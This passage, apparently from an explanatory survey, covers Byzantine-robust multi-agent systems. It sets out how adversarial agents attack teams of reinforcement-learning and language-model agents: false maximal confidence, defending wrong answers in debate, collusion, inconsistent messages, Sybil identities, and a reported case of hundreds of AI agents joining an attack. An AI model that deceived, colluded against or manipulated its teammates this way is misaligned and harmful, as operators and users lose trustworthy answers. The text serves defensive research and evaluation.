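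Which mistake is worse depends on how likely an attack is. If there is one adversary with probability q and otherwise none, a load of seven earns 7(1 − q) on average and a load of six always earns 6. Planning for the adversary earns more on average once q exceeds 1/7, or about 14%.

The harm from assuming the wrong number of adversaries also depends on the task. When drones search separate sectors for one point each, a team that plans for too few adversaries loses little, because each unexpected adversary forfeits only the point for its own sector. In the voting experiment of Mao and colleagues, planning for too few adversaries and planning for too many both reduced the team's reward.

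### What the limit leaves open

After the designer chooses f, the adversaries can still send any message, take any action and coordinate with one another. They also effectively know the policy π, because the worst-case value is the lowest return over all their behaviours, including those that only someone who had studied π would find. With five possible actions at each of 100 steps, a single adversary can choose from 5¹⁰⁰ sequences of actions, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

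Adding adversaries makes an attack both more harmful and harder to simulate. When the honest policies are fixed, a single adversary faces an ordinary learning problem. Li and colleagues show that two or more adversaries face a Dec-POMDP, the same kind of problem as the honest team, because they have to coordinate while each sees only its own observations. A designer who simulates three adversaries therefore has to train a hostile team alongside the honest one.

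The objective also assumes that the coalition stays the same. Suppose seven drones take turns, each searching one sector alone, and each search earns one point. One fixed adversary spoils only its own turn, so the team keeps six points. If a different drone could be hostile at each step, the team could lose all seven points, even with never more than one adversary at a time.

Sun and Wang's backward calculation of the worst case assumes one fixed coalition. If the designer knows only that there is at most one adversary, a calculation that picks the worst coalition again at every step can treat a different agent as the adversary each time. In the search example, that calculation gives zero, but the true worst case is six.

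Li and colleagues assume that the adversary stays the same for one episode, while Sun and Wang make the stronger assumption that the coalition stays the same for all episodes. The median-of-means rule for shared training needs neither assumption, because its guarantee holds even if the set of f adversaries changes every round.

The objective already covers intermittent attacks, because an adversary that may do anything may also behave well most of the time. A designer who expects attacks to be rare can give the adversaries a *fault budget*, which limits how often they attack. Suppose the seven drones make ten lifts, and at most one drone lets go on each lift.

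| Lifts that an adversary may sabotage | Guaranteed points with a load of 6 | With a load of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 60 | 63 |
| 2 of 10 | 60 | 56 |
| All 10 | 60 | 0 |

If the adversary has a budget of one fault, the team does better to lift seven every time and accept one failure, but if the budget is two or more, the team should lift six. During training, a simulated adversary with a budget can learn to save its faults for when they do the most damage.

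A corruption budget makes the policy less cautious, but the guarantee then also depends on the assumed size of the budget, which may be wrong. Sun and Wang point out that a guarantee for a limited amount of corruption doesn't carry over to their model, in which the coalition may interfere at every step.

The limit on f also doesn't cover attacks during training. Li and colleagues assume that honest agents can use the full state and information about one another while they train, and that the honest agents' policies stay fixed during the attack. A drone that is already hostile during training can corrupt the policy itself, so the team would need one of the defences against update attacks. Sun and Wang's model, by contrast, allows the coalition to act while the team learns.

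### Beliefs about who is hostile

A team that knows there is at most one adversary can try to work out who it is. Li and colleagues model this as a *Bayesian game*, in which each player receives a private *type* at random before play starts, here 0 for an honest agent and 1 for an adversary. The types are fixed for the episode, and at most one agent has type 1. In training, half of the episodes have no adversary, and in the other half every agent is equally likely to be the adversary. With seven drones, each has a 1/14 chance of being the adversary in a given episode.

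As the episode goes on, each agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the explanations that fit what the agent has seen. An honest drone knows that it isn't the adversary, so it starts at 7/13 (54%) for a fully honest team and 1/13 (8%) for each teammate. Suppose an honest drone turns back at one step in ten because of the wind, and a hostile one at eight in ten. When drone 3 turns back once, the probability that it is hostile becomes

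0.8 / (0.8 + 12 × 0.1) = 40%.

After a second time it is 84%, and after a third it is 98%. The honest drones can then rely on their other teammates as usual and plan around drone 3.

Unlike W_f(π), this objective averages over which agent, if any, is the adversary, though it still assumes that each possible adversary behaves as harmfully as it can. A policy can therefore score well and still do badly against one particular adversary, if that adversary is unlikely enough. In the lifting example, when the chance of an adversary is 50%, the average favours the same load as the worst case does, which is six. When the chance is 10%, the average favours a load of seven, which one adversary can bring down.

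Li and colleagues compare two kinds of equilibrium, meaning a pair of honest and adversarial policies in which neither side can do better by changing its own policy. In an *ex ante* equilibrium, the honest policy is the best response to the initial probabilities. In an *ex interim* equilibrium, it also takes current beliefs into account. They prove that both equilibria exist, though the policies may have to be randomised. They also prove that, as the episode grows longer, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy against the worst adversary, whichever agent that is.

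The proof relies on the team's beliefs converging on the truth, which happens only if an adversary behaves differently from an honest agent. If the adversary copies the honest policy exactly, Bayes' rule leaves the odds that it is an adversary unchanged. In the lifting example, a team that allows for such copying keeps lifting six units. If the team instead expects adversaries to let go every time, it becomes certain that everyone is honest after all seven drones pull together once. It then moves up to seven units, and the adversary can drop the load.

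The other requirement is that the true coalition starts with a probability above zero. Suppose drones 3 and 5 are both hostile and each turns back three times. A drone that has ruled out the possibility of two adversaries ends up 99% sure that one of the two is hostile, with the probability split evenly between them. It assigns zero probability to both being hostile, and further evidence can't change that.

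In practice, an agent can't apply Bayes' rule exactly, because it would need to know its teammates' policies. Li and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict the types from an agent's history. They score its prediction for each agent separately, so the network could in principle flag two drones at once, but its training includes no such case.

The honest policies and the simulated adversary learn together. The convergence proof requires the adversary to learn much faster, so that it is always close to the most harmful response to the current honest policies. Higher learning rates made the adversary unstable in one experimental task, so Li and colleagues gave it more updates instead. The proof also assumes that a stable equilibrium exists for each set of types, and Li and colleagues do not determine how much training it takes to reach one.

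### Tests with one adversary

Li and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. After training the team, they froze its policies and trained a new adversary against them. They did this with five random seeds for each agent the adversary could control.

| Task | Agents | Attacks | Highest return possible under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Collecting food | 4 | 20 | 1.0 |
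| StarCraft, against three enemy marines | 4 | 20 | 20 |

In the matching game, two agents play 100 rounds and must choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. An honest agent with a hostile partner can do no better than choose at random, which succeeds about half the time and gives the maximum of 50. Random choices work because both agents act at the same moment, so this adversary is blind in the sense used for the raft example. The adversary is also half the team, so a guarantee that requires an honest majority would not apply.

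The method came close to the maximum in all three tasks. It did as well as a version that was told who the adversary was, so having to infer the adversary's identity hardly reduced the team's performance. Li and colleagues also tested the method against agents that acted at random, noise in one agent's observations and adversaries trained against other teams. Across all the attacks, the method earned on average 5.81% more than the alternatives in the matching game, 5.88% more in collecting food and 25.45% more in StarCraft.

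Recordings of the StarCraft games show how the other teams lost. In one, the hostile marine moved down the map and drew two teammates after it, leaving the third to face three enemies alone. In another, the team had trained against adversaries but didn't update its beliefs. The hostile marine advanced, and two damaged teammates fell back as if it were coming to help, which exposed a weaker teammate to enemy fire. The marines trained with beliefs kept shooting at one enemy at a time and shielded their damaged teammates.

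Preparing for an adversary didn't noticeably reduce the team's return when there was none. This is partly because, during training, Li and colleagues saved a more robust version of the policy only if it cooperated as well as before. The result shows that a policy can become more robust without a noticeable loss of return in these tasks, but not that this is true in general.

The tests also limited what the adversary could do. In StarCraft it couldn't shoot its teammates, and in the food task Li and colleagues switched off collisions so that it couldn't block them. They made the StarCraft task by adding a fourth marine to a standard three-against-three battle, so with one adversary, three honest marines still faced three enemies. With two adversaries, only two honest marines would have faced them. No test had more than one adversary at a time, so the tests don't show how the method performs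 when its assumption about the number of adversaries is wrong. Sun and colleagues did test three adversaries, more than their method assumed, but that test concerned false messages.

### Limiting strength instead of number

M3DDPG, a 2019 method described by Li and colleagues, makes almost the opposite assumption. Each agent prepares for all the others to act against it together, but each of them may change its action only slightly. In the lifting example, if each of the seven drones may pull 1% less than it should, the total pull is 6.93 units. One drone that lets go removes a whole unit. If the designer limited only the size of each drone's change, covering that loss would require letting every drone pull 1/7, or about 14%, less.

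Larger permitted changes make learning harder. Li and colleagues found that M3DDPG's policies couldn't converge in fully cooperative tasks if the changes were large, so they used the largest that still allowed full cooperation. With RMAAC, a method that prepares for false observations, they had to reduce the permitted error from 0.5 to 0.05 before the agents could learn at all in the matching game. The comparison isn't entirely fair to M3DDPG, which is meant for continuous actions such as speeds. Discrete actions such as "left" or "right" can't be changed slightly, so Li and colleagues changed the probabilities of the actions instead.

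M3DDPG trains agents to handle many slightly hostile teammates, but its original tests had only one agent that consistently acted against the team.

In *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who can take over any group of up to f agents after training and control them completely. Because the agents needn't share a reward, there may be no single return to maximise, so Nika and colleagues look for a robust version of a *Nash equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. They prove that a robust equilibrium always exists and give a method of computing it that converges under standard assumptions. They also propose a more practical training method, in which gradient steps that improve the agents' policies compete with steps that strengthen the attack, and report that it made agents more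 resilient both in cooperative tasks and in tasks that mix cooperation with competition.

When a team shares one reward, an equilibrium is a weaker goal than v_f. If six of seven drones have prepared for a load of four units, the seventh gains nothing by preparing alone for six units. The team may then stay at four, although all seven would do better if they changed together.

| Approach | Who may be hostile | What they may do |
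|---|---|---|
| M3DDPG | All teammates | Change their actions slightly |
| Li and colleagues | At most one agent, fixed for the episode | Take any action |
| Nika and colleagues | Any group of up to f agents | Anything, but only after training |
| Sun and Wang | One unknown coalition of any size, fixed for all episodes | Replace its part of the plan at any step |
| Fault budget | Depends on the design | Interfere a limited number of times |

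The worst-case values of these approaches aren't directly comparable. Sun and Wang's benchmark, v*, is the best a team can guarantee against the one coalition it actually faces. If that coalition has at most f members, v* is at least as high as v_f, because a policy for v_f also has to withstand all the other coalitions.

### The cost of training and testing for more adversaries

With ten drones, the training scheme of Li and colleagues includes an adversary in half of the episodes, so each drone is the adversary in one episode out of 20. If the designer allowed up to three adversaries, there would be 175 possible groups of them, and dividing the same half of the episodes equally would give each group one episode in 350. The team would get far less practice against each group, and some groups would need quite different responses.

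Testing also requires more computation. Five attacks on each of ten drones require 50 training runs for the attacker. Five on every coalition of exactly three drones require 600, or 49,400 in a fleet of 40. If the drones are interchangeable, testing one coalition of each size can be enough, which saves most of this work. But if only one drone has an infrared camera, for example, the designer has to test coalitions with and without that drone separately.

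In theory, the designer could skip the smaller coalitions, because three adversaries can do anything one can. But a learning algorithm may find the best attack for one agent and miss the best attack for three, which have to coordinate. If three simulated adversaries do less damage than one in a test, the algorithm has failed to find their best attack, so the result isn't evidence that the team is safer with three.

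## Do the bounds hold for teams of language-model agents?

*Language-model agents* are programs that use a large language model such as GPT-4o to read messages and reply in ordinary text. When an attack does little damage in a test of these agents, it is hard to tell whether the team is robust or the attack is weak. Some teams gave correct answers with far more adversaries than the one-third theorem allows, while others failed to agree even when every member was honest.

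### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng and colleagues make the boldest claim, that a team of seven agents can reach the correct answer even when six are malicious. They arranged the agents in six types of network, including a complete network, a chain, and a star (where all messages pass through one central agent). The tasks were school mathematics problems, commonsense questions, and safety questions such as how to kill someone in a video game, which sounds dangerous but is harmless. Each task had ten questions.

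The malicious agents were weaker models that had the same instructions as the honest agent and didn't try to mislead anyone. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo was the weaker model when GPT-4o-mini was the honest agent. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that the stronger model usually answered correctly and the weaker one often got wrong.

Zheng and colleagues' method, *confidence-weighted voting*, gives more influence to agents that are more likely to be right. Confidence is measured either by having each agent state a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer, or by using a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from the model's internal activations whether the answer is correct. They trained the probes on answers already marked right or wrong. On test questions, the best probes classified about 85% of mathematics answers correctly.

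In the vote, each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The team then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. If one agent answers 43 with confidence 0.95 and six answer 40 with confidence 0.80, the team's answer is 43.

The table shows the results for the mathematics problems with six malicious agents.

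| Network | Stated confidence: agents right at the start | Stated confidence: team's answer right | Probe: agents right at the end | Probe: team's answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Chain | 70% | 100% | 43% | 100% |
| Star, malicious centre | 67% | 90% | 29% | 100% |

In the complete network, 70% of the agents were right at the start, so the six malicious agents must have solved at least 65% of the problems. If they had always been wrong, at most one agent in seven (14%) would have been right. In the tests with the probe, the starting figure was exactly 14%, so the weaker model got every question wrong. The method that relied on stated confidence did worse on the safety questions, where the team's answer was right only 20% to 40% of the time, depending on the network.

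### What the one-third theorem rules out

Under the theorem, no protocol without signatures can guarantee agreement among the honest agents when n ≤ 3f. A team with six malicious members out of seven is well past this limit, but it doesn't test the theorem because that requires at least two honest agents. The team's only honest agent has no other honest agent to disagree with, so it can satisfy both agreement and strong validity by ignoring everyone and keeping its own answer.

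The theorem also covers the most harmful behaviour possible, and a weaker model doing its best is far from that. Such a model reports its confidence as honestly as it can, and it doesn't send different answers to different teammates, which is the behaviour the ring argument relies on.

The agents can also check a mathematics answer for themselves, because a mathematics problem has one right answer, which a capable agent can work out alone. In the generals' problem, "converge" and "carry on" are equally legitimate proposals, and nothing outside the messages indicates which one the honest agents started with. The probe adds outside information because it was trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect. It plays the same role as the satellite image that would let a server tell the low world from the high world.

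Finally, Zheng and colleagues measure how often the team's answer is correct, whereas the theorem concerns whether all honest agents settle on the same answer in every possible run. In the star with a malicious centre, the team's answer was always right, although only two of the seven agents held it at the end. Even ten successes in ten independent trials would not show that every run succeeds, because they would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

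The experiment therefore shows that a team of poor solvers can succeed with the help of one good solver when there is a reliable way to identify the good one, which doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Teams that never finish

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a task that comes much closer to the theorem's agreement condition. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and the team must agree on one number. No agent has reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sends everyone a proposal and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. In a *valid consensus*, the game stops with all honest agents holding the same number, which one of them had at the start.

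Without any adversaries, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in valid consensus. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Warning the agents that adversaries might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Ordinary software can solve this problem easily. If every agent adopted the lowest number it saw, an honest team would agree after one round. The theorem assumes that honest agents carry out their algorithm without error, but language-model agents have to invent a method as they talk. Even an agent that is trying to cooperate counts as faulty under the theorem if it keeps changing its number or doesn't vote to stop when it should. The actual f can therefore be above zero in a team with no adversaries.

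Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest agents running the larger model, and ran 25 games for each number of adversaries. They report that the success rate collapsed with even one adversary. Most failures were games that ran out of time, which in distributed systems is called a loss of *liveness*, the ability to finish. The team rarely stopped without a valid consensus.

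With one, two or three adversaries, these teams satisfy n > 3f, so a suitable protocol could guarantee agreement. The adversaries were also weaker than the theorem allows, because each had to send the same message to everyone. The teams therefore had enough honest agents but lacked a reliable protocol.

The design of the game may explain some of the timeouts. With three or four adversaries, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop in the same round, so one hesitant agent can keep the game going. The adversaries are also told that an expired game counts as a win and that voting to continue is usually the best choice. Berdoz and colleagues did not test other strategies, so an adversary with different instructions might cause more wrong decisions.

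### Who judges the answers?

Confidence-weighted voting is easy to exploit if agents report their own confidence. An adversary can claim a confidence of 1.0, and every less confident neighbour will copy its answer. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this attack in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* and proposed a defence in which the agent receiving an answer decides how far to trust it.

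In their method, each agent solves the problem, sends its answer to its neighbours and scores every answer, including its own, from 0 to 1. It then discards up to f of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and decides whether to change its own answer. The discarding step is the trimming rule of LeBlanc and colleagues with scores in place of numbers, except that it trims only the low end. The agents repeat the procedure for six rounds, so a team of seven makes 91 calls to its language models for each question.

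The table compares the two methods in complete networks of seven agents. Four agents are strong and honest, and the other three are either adversaries or weaker honest models.

| Questions | Strong model | Adversaries | Strong agents right at the start | After stated-confidence voting | After receivers' scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% | 50% | 78% |
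| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 1 | about 84% | 17% | 82% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | about 76% | 0% | 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

One falsely confident agent was enough to ruin the vote. The new method prevented most of the damage, but the strong agents in all four tests still scored slightly lower than they had at the start. On the HMMT problems, from a mathematics competition, each GPT-5.6 Sol agent would have done better alone. Weaker teammates often benefited, and their accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 26% to 34%. In another test with smaller models, both the strong and weak agents improved.

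The method requires that each reliable agent have at most f unreliable neighbours and that the network be (f + 1)-robust. In a complete network, this means n > 2f, so more than half the agents must be reliable. Lee and colleagues count weak honest models as unreliable because they often make mistakes. A complete network of seven agents with one adversary and two weak models therefore has f = 3, the most it can tolerate.

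They prove that any answer an honest agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring honest answer, counting its own, and that discarding answers can't split the network into separate groups. Neither result guarantees a correct answer. Suppose f = 3 and an honest agent is impressed by the three adversaries' arguments. It scores their answers at 0.9, its own at 0.8 and those of its three honest teammates at 0.7. It then discards its honest teammates' answers and keeps the three false ones. Both results still hold, the second because the links that keep the network together can all lead from adversaries.

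The attack in the experiments was unlikely to cause this. The adversary sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question, which a capable agent can easily reject. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of adversarial behaviour, and that an overconfident agent might reject correct answers from its neighbours. Every network they tested also met the robustness condition, so the results don't show how much the condition matters in practice.

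*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which a separate group of agents judges the answers. *Workers* answer the question independently, and *evaluators* score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as logical consistency. The system uses the geometric median to combine the evaluators' scores for each answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. Digital signatures and a broadcast protocol ensure that all evaluators work from the same answers and scores, as long as messages arrive within a known time.

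Jo and Park require an honest majority among the workers and also among the evaluators. With seven of each, an attacker who controls four evaluators violates this assumption, even though ten of the 14 agents are honest. The condition on evaluators appears to matter more, because one good worker is enough if the evaluators recognise its answer, and adding good workers doesn't help if the evaluators are corrupt.

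In one test, eight honest evaluators and a varying number of dishonest ones scored ten answers, one of them from a malicious worker. The dishonest evaluators gave that answer 100 points and every other answer zero. The system chose an honest worker's answer when there were up to six dishonest evaluators, but it chose the malicious worker's answer when there were seven, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest.

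The geometric median is the likely reason. By the formula that Cao and Lai use, its error can reach 8 times the honest evaluators' distance from the true score when six of 14 evaluators are dishonest, and 16 times when seven of 15 are. The honest evaluators disagreed, giving the best answer between 66 and 100 points. The ordinary median of the total scores would have kept the honest answer ahead, by 66 points to 39, even with seven dishonest evaluators.

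An honest majority of evaluators can also be wrong. In the same example, an incorrect answer ranked fourth out of ten, ahead of two correct ones. Jo and Park report that the system was right 71% of the time on 100 difficult exam questions.

### One deceptive agent

Many language-model teams have no such defence. In a *mixture of agents*, several models draft answers, a second layer revises them, and a final model combines the results. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a mixture of seven agents, with three in each of the first two layers and one at the end. A judge preferred its answers to those of an earlier GPT-4 model 49.2% of the time. Instructing one agent to argue for the opposite conclusion lowered the figure to 37.9%, which cancelled the whole gain from using a mixture.

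The damage was greater in a reading test. Wolf and colleagues divided a long passage among the agents, and the final model had to answer questions without seeing any of it. It answered 37.9% of them correctly on its own and 92.8% with help from honest agents. One deceptive agent in the second layer reduced accuracy to 44.3%, removing almost nine tenths of the improvement.

This team easily satisfies n > 3f, with n = 7 and f = 1. But the final model reads only three arguments, so a third of what it reads is false. No rule limits the influence of any one argument, and honest agents can't easily contradict claims about parts of the passage they haven't seen. Wolf and colleagues chose this example because it was the most severe they found. They also propose defences that recover most of the lost performance.

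Deception can also work through debate, in which agents read one another's answers and revise their own. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, put one adversary in a team of three and told it to defend a plausible wrong answer. They measured how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on problems that all the honest agents had answered correctly at the start. For Llama-3.1-70B on hard mathematics problems, this happened 13.6% of the time in an all-honest team and 30.8% of the time with the adversary.

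Replacing one of the two honest Llama agents with an honest agent from another model family, gpt-oss-120b, reduced the rate to 6.1%. This may be because different models make different mistakes, but gpt-oss-120b may also have been better at mathematics. With GPT-4.1 agents, the adversary raised the rate only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

### When the adversaries collude

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several adversary strategies in a debate among five agents. A separate model, the orchestrator, assigned the task and gave the final answer. Colluding adversaries all defended the same wrong answer, independent ones each chose their own, and inconsistent ones sent different first answers to different teammates. The table shows how often an attack caused the team to get a question wrong that it had answered correctly without the attack, with GPT-4o as the model.

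| Strategy | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 14.81% | 16.98% | 28.30% |
| Independent | 7.55% | 11.32% | 11.32% |
| Inconsistent | – | – | 5.66% |

Collusion was the most effective attack, but even with three of the five agents colluding, the team kept more than 70% of its correct answers. A majority vote could have lost all of them. The orchestrator can weigh the evidence for each answer instead of counting votes, so outside knowledge again makes up for the missing majority. In a related test, three agents received forged documents naming the wrong person, and the orchestrator still chose the other two agents' answer.

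Inconsistent messages reduced accuracy the least, although the one-third proof relies on them to make honest agents reach different decisions. Here, the orchestrator alone decides the team's answer, so adversaries gain little by dividing the other agents, and doing so weakens support for any single wrong answer. The attack succeeded every time it targeted the orchestrator itself. The majority bounds for teams with a server also depend on the server being honest.

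Stronger models resisted collusion better. With three colluding agents, the failure rate was 6.90% for GPT-5 and 3.28% for GPT-6 Astra. The test had only 100 questions, so these rates represent at most six failures for GPT-5 and two for GPT-6 Astra. The rates may also partly reflect the adversaries' fixed instructions, since an attacker that adapted to a stronger model might do better against it.

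The adversaries in Berdoz and colleagues' study come closest to being adaptive, because they read the game's history and plan their next move. But none of these studies trained an adversary to find the messages that would most damage a particular team, as Sun and colleagues and Mao and colleagues did for reinforcement learning agents.

### Average behaviour and proven tolerance

Only two of the seven studies offer a guarantee of any kind, and both guarantees concern the step that combines or filters answers.

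| Study | Honest agents required | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | No condition (tested with 1 of 7) | Average accuracy with weaker models as adversaries |
| Berdoz and colleagues | No condition (tested with 8 of 9 to 8 of 12) | Average rate of agreement under one strategy |
| Wolf and colleagues | No condition (tested mainly with 6 of 7) | Average loss from deceptive agents |
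| Nilayam and colleagues | No condition (tested with 2 of 3) | Average rate at which honest agents abandon correct answers |
| Liu and colleagues | No condition (tested with 2 to 4 of 5) | Average failure rate under fixed instructions |
| Lee and colleagues | At most f unreliable neighbours per reliable agent; a reliable majority in a complete network | Proof about which answers survive the filter, plus average accuracy |
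| Jo and Park | A majority of workers and a majority of evaluators | Known error limit for the geometric median, plus average accuracy |

Proving that a whole team tolerates f adversaries requires knowing how its honest members respond to every possible message. A few lines of algebra are enough to work this out for the median. Nobody has a comparable result for a language model, and an untried persuasive message might change its answer.

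A designer can avoid part of this problem by letting the models propose answers and using ordinary software to exchange and count them. The classical bounds then apply to the software. For example, if n > 3f and messages arrive on time, every honest agent's software can obtain the same list of answers and apply the same rule to it, however persuasive the adversaries are. The agents would then always finish and agree, but their answer could still be wrong.

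## What if the assumed number is wrong, or adversaries reach half?

If a team contains more than the f adversaries its designer planned for, the damage depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose four honest drones place the boat at 9, 10, 11 and 12 km, and three adversaries all report 1000 km. A server set to tolerate two adversaries removes two values from each end of the list, averages 11, 12 and 1000, and sends the search to 341 km. The median still gives 12 km because it doesn't use f. But it also fails once adversaries reach half the team.

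An operator can get f wrong even after inspecting every drone, because one attacker may pose as several drones or one fault may affect several at once.

### One attacker with many names

A tolerance bound applies to the number of agents, but a server can count only identities, such as the names or keys attached to messages. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes how one participant can forge several identities. If a fleet has six honest drones and one hostile drone that poses as three, it no longer satisfies n > 3f. If the hostile drone poses as six, half the identities belong to it and n > 2f fails too. Signatures don't prevent this, because the hostile drone can create a separate key for each invented name.

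If each of f hostile drones uses g identities, most identities are honest only when h > gf. With g = 5, hostile drones must make up less than one sixth of the fleet. Douceur gives a simpler and stricter rule, under which a system that can tolerate a share φ of faulty identities can tolerate a share φ/g of faulty participants. The majority condition sets φ at one half, so with g = 5 the limit is 10%.

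The fleet could test whether each newcomer has its own computing resources before accepting its identity. Douceur argues that two strangers can directly prove they are different only by doing something that neither could do alone. He suggests three tests: answering a broadcast within a short time, storing a large amount of data that can't be compressed, or solving a puzzle. To solve the puzzle, the newcomer must find an input whose hash, a scrambled code of fixed length, ends in a given number of zero bits. Each extra zero doubles the work, but the server can check the answer with one calculation.

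These tests limit the number of false identities but don't eliminate them. The weakest honest drone has to be able to pass, so an attacker with a computer 50 times as powerful can pass as 50 drones. The server must also test everyone at the same time, because a single machine can pass any number of tests given one after another. The storage test is a partial exception because the server can keep asking for new excerpts of the data, but each drone must then keep most of its storage filled with that data.

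Existing members could instead vouch for newcomers. But if three vouchers are enough, three hostile members can admit as many false identities as they like. Even a lone attacker with no more power than the weakest drone can get several identities admitted if the members don't coordinate their tests. If twelve honest drones test newcomers at different times, for example, the attacker can present one name to the first three, another to the next three, and so on, and end up with four identities that each have three honest vouchers.

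To keep false identities out, a fleet without a central authority would therefore need members with nearly equal resources, tests that all members run at the same moment, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are adversaries. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large distributed system. The alternative is a trusted authority that certifies each identity. The fleet's owner can fill this role by installing one certified key in each drone before take-off, but anyone who takes over the certification can add adversaries at will.

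Some systems rely implicitly on an authority. Douceur's example is a storage network that identifies computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depends on the organisation that allocates them. He warns that a seemingly unrelated change to the address system can remove the protection this reliance provides.

### One cause, many failures

Certified identities can show that there are seven drones, but not that they fail independently. Suppose each drone has a 10% chance of failing on a mission. The table compares three possibilities. In the middle row, there is a 1% chance that a shared fault disables every drone. Other failures are independent, and each drone's total risk is still 10%.

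| Cause of failure | At least 4 of 7 fail | At least 11 of 21 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.27% | 0.00014% |
| Shared in one tenth of each drone's failures | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Always shared | 10% | 10% |

If drones fail independently, tripling the size of the team makes a failed majority about 2,000 times less likely, but the larger team is hardly safer if just a tenth of each drone's failures are shared.

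The same problem arises with deliberate attacks. If all seven drones run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it could take over all of them. The designer should therefore set f to at least the size of the largest group that one cause could corrupt. If three suppliers provide three, two and two drones, a flaw in one supplier's drones can corrupt up to three, so f should be at least 3. With f = 3, seven drones satisfy n > 2f but not n > 3f. To satisfy n > 3f, no supplier may provide more than two drones, so the fleet needs at least four suppliers.

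Using different suppliers helps only if they make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two universities wrote separately. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

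In a million further tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if they had failed independently. Some of these joint failures involved programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer remembered only one of these angles.

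A vote among all 27 programs would still have been right every time, because no more than eight ever failed together. Knight and Leveson conclude only that such a vote may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independence predicts. They caution that the result may not extend to other programs. Some advocates of the voting method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

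In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Five coding tools produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

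Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three deciding by majority. About 68% of the possible groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each, and none failed more than 419 times, so voting apparently removed most individual errors and left the shared ones.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test in which twelve models solved 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

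Language models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. Replacing a team's models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

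Shared errors also help an adversary. If three honest agents in a team of seven make the same mistake, one adversary can join them to give the wrong answer a majority of four, even though six of the seven agents are honest.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much accuracy a majority vote can lose. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some of the loss could also come from weaker models outvoting the best one.

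Averaging numerical estimates has the same weakness. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three language models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If all three are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by only 15%, compared with 67% for independent forecasters. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would reduce it by only 23%.

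A large share of a team can also turn harmful together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents joined an attack, although they were not running a Byzantine-tolerant protocol.

Designers can't simply measure how independent their agents are and set f accordingly. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. For example, to confirm that a majority fails less than once in a million missions, an operator would have to observe millions of missions.

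### Working without an honest majority

Each method below replaces one premise of the two-worlds argument, so it can still offer a guarantee when at least half the team is adversarial.

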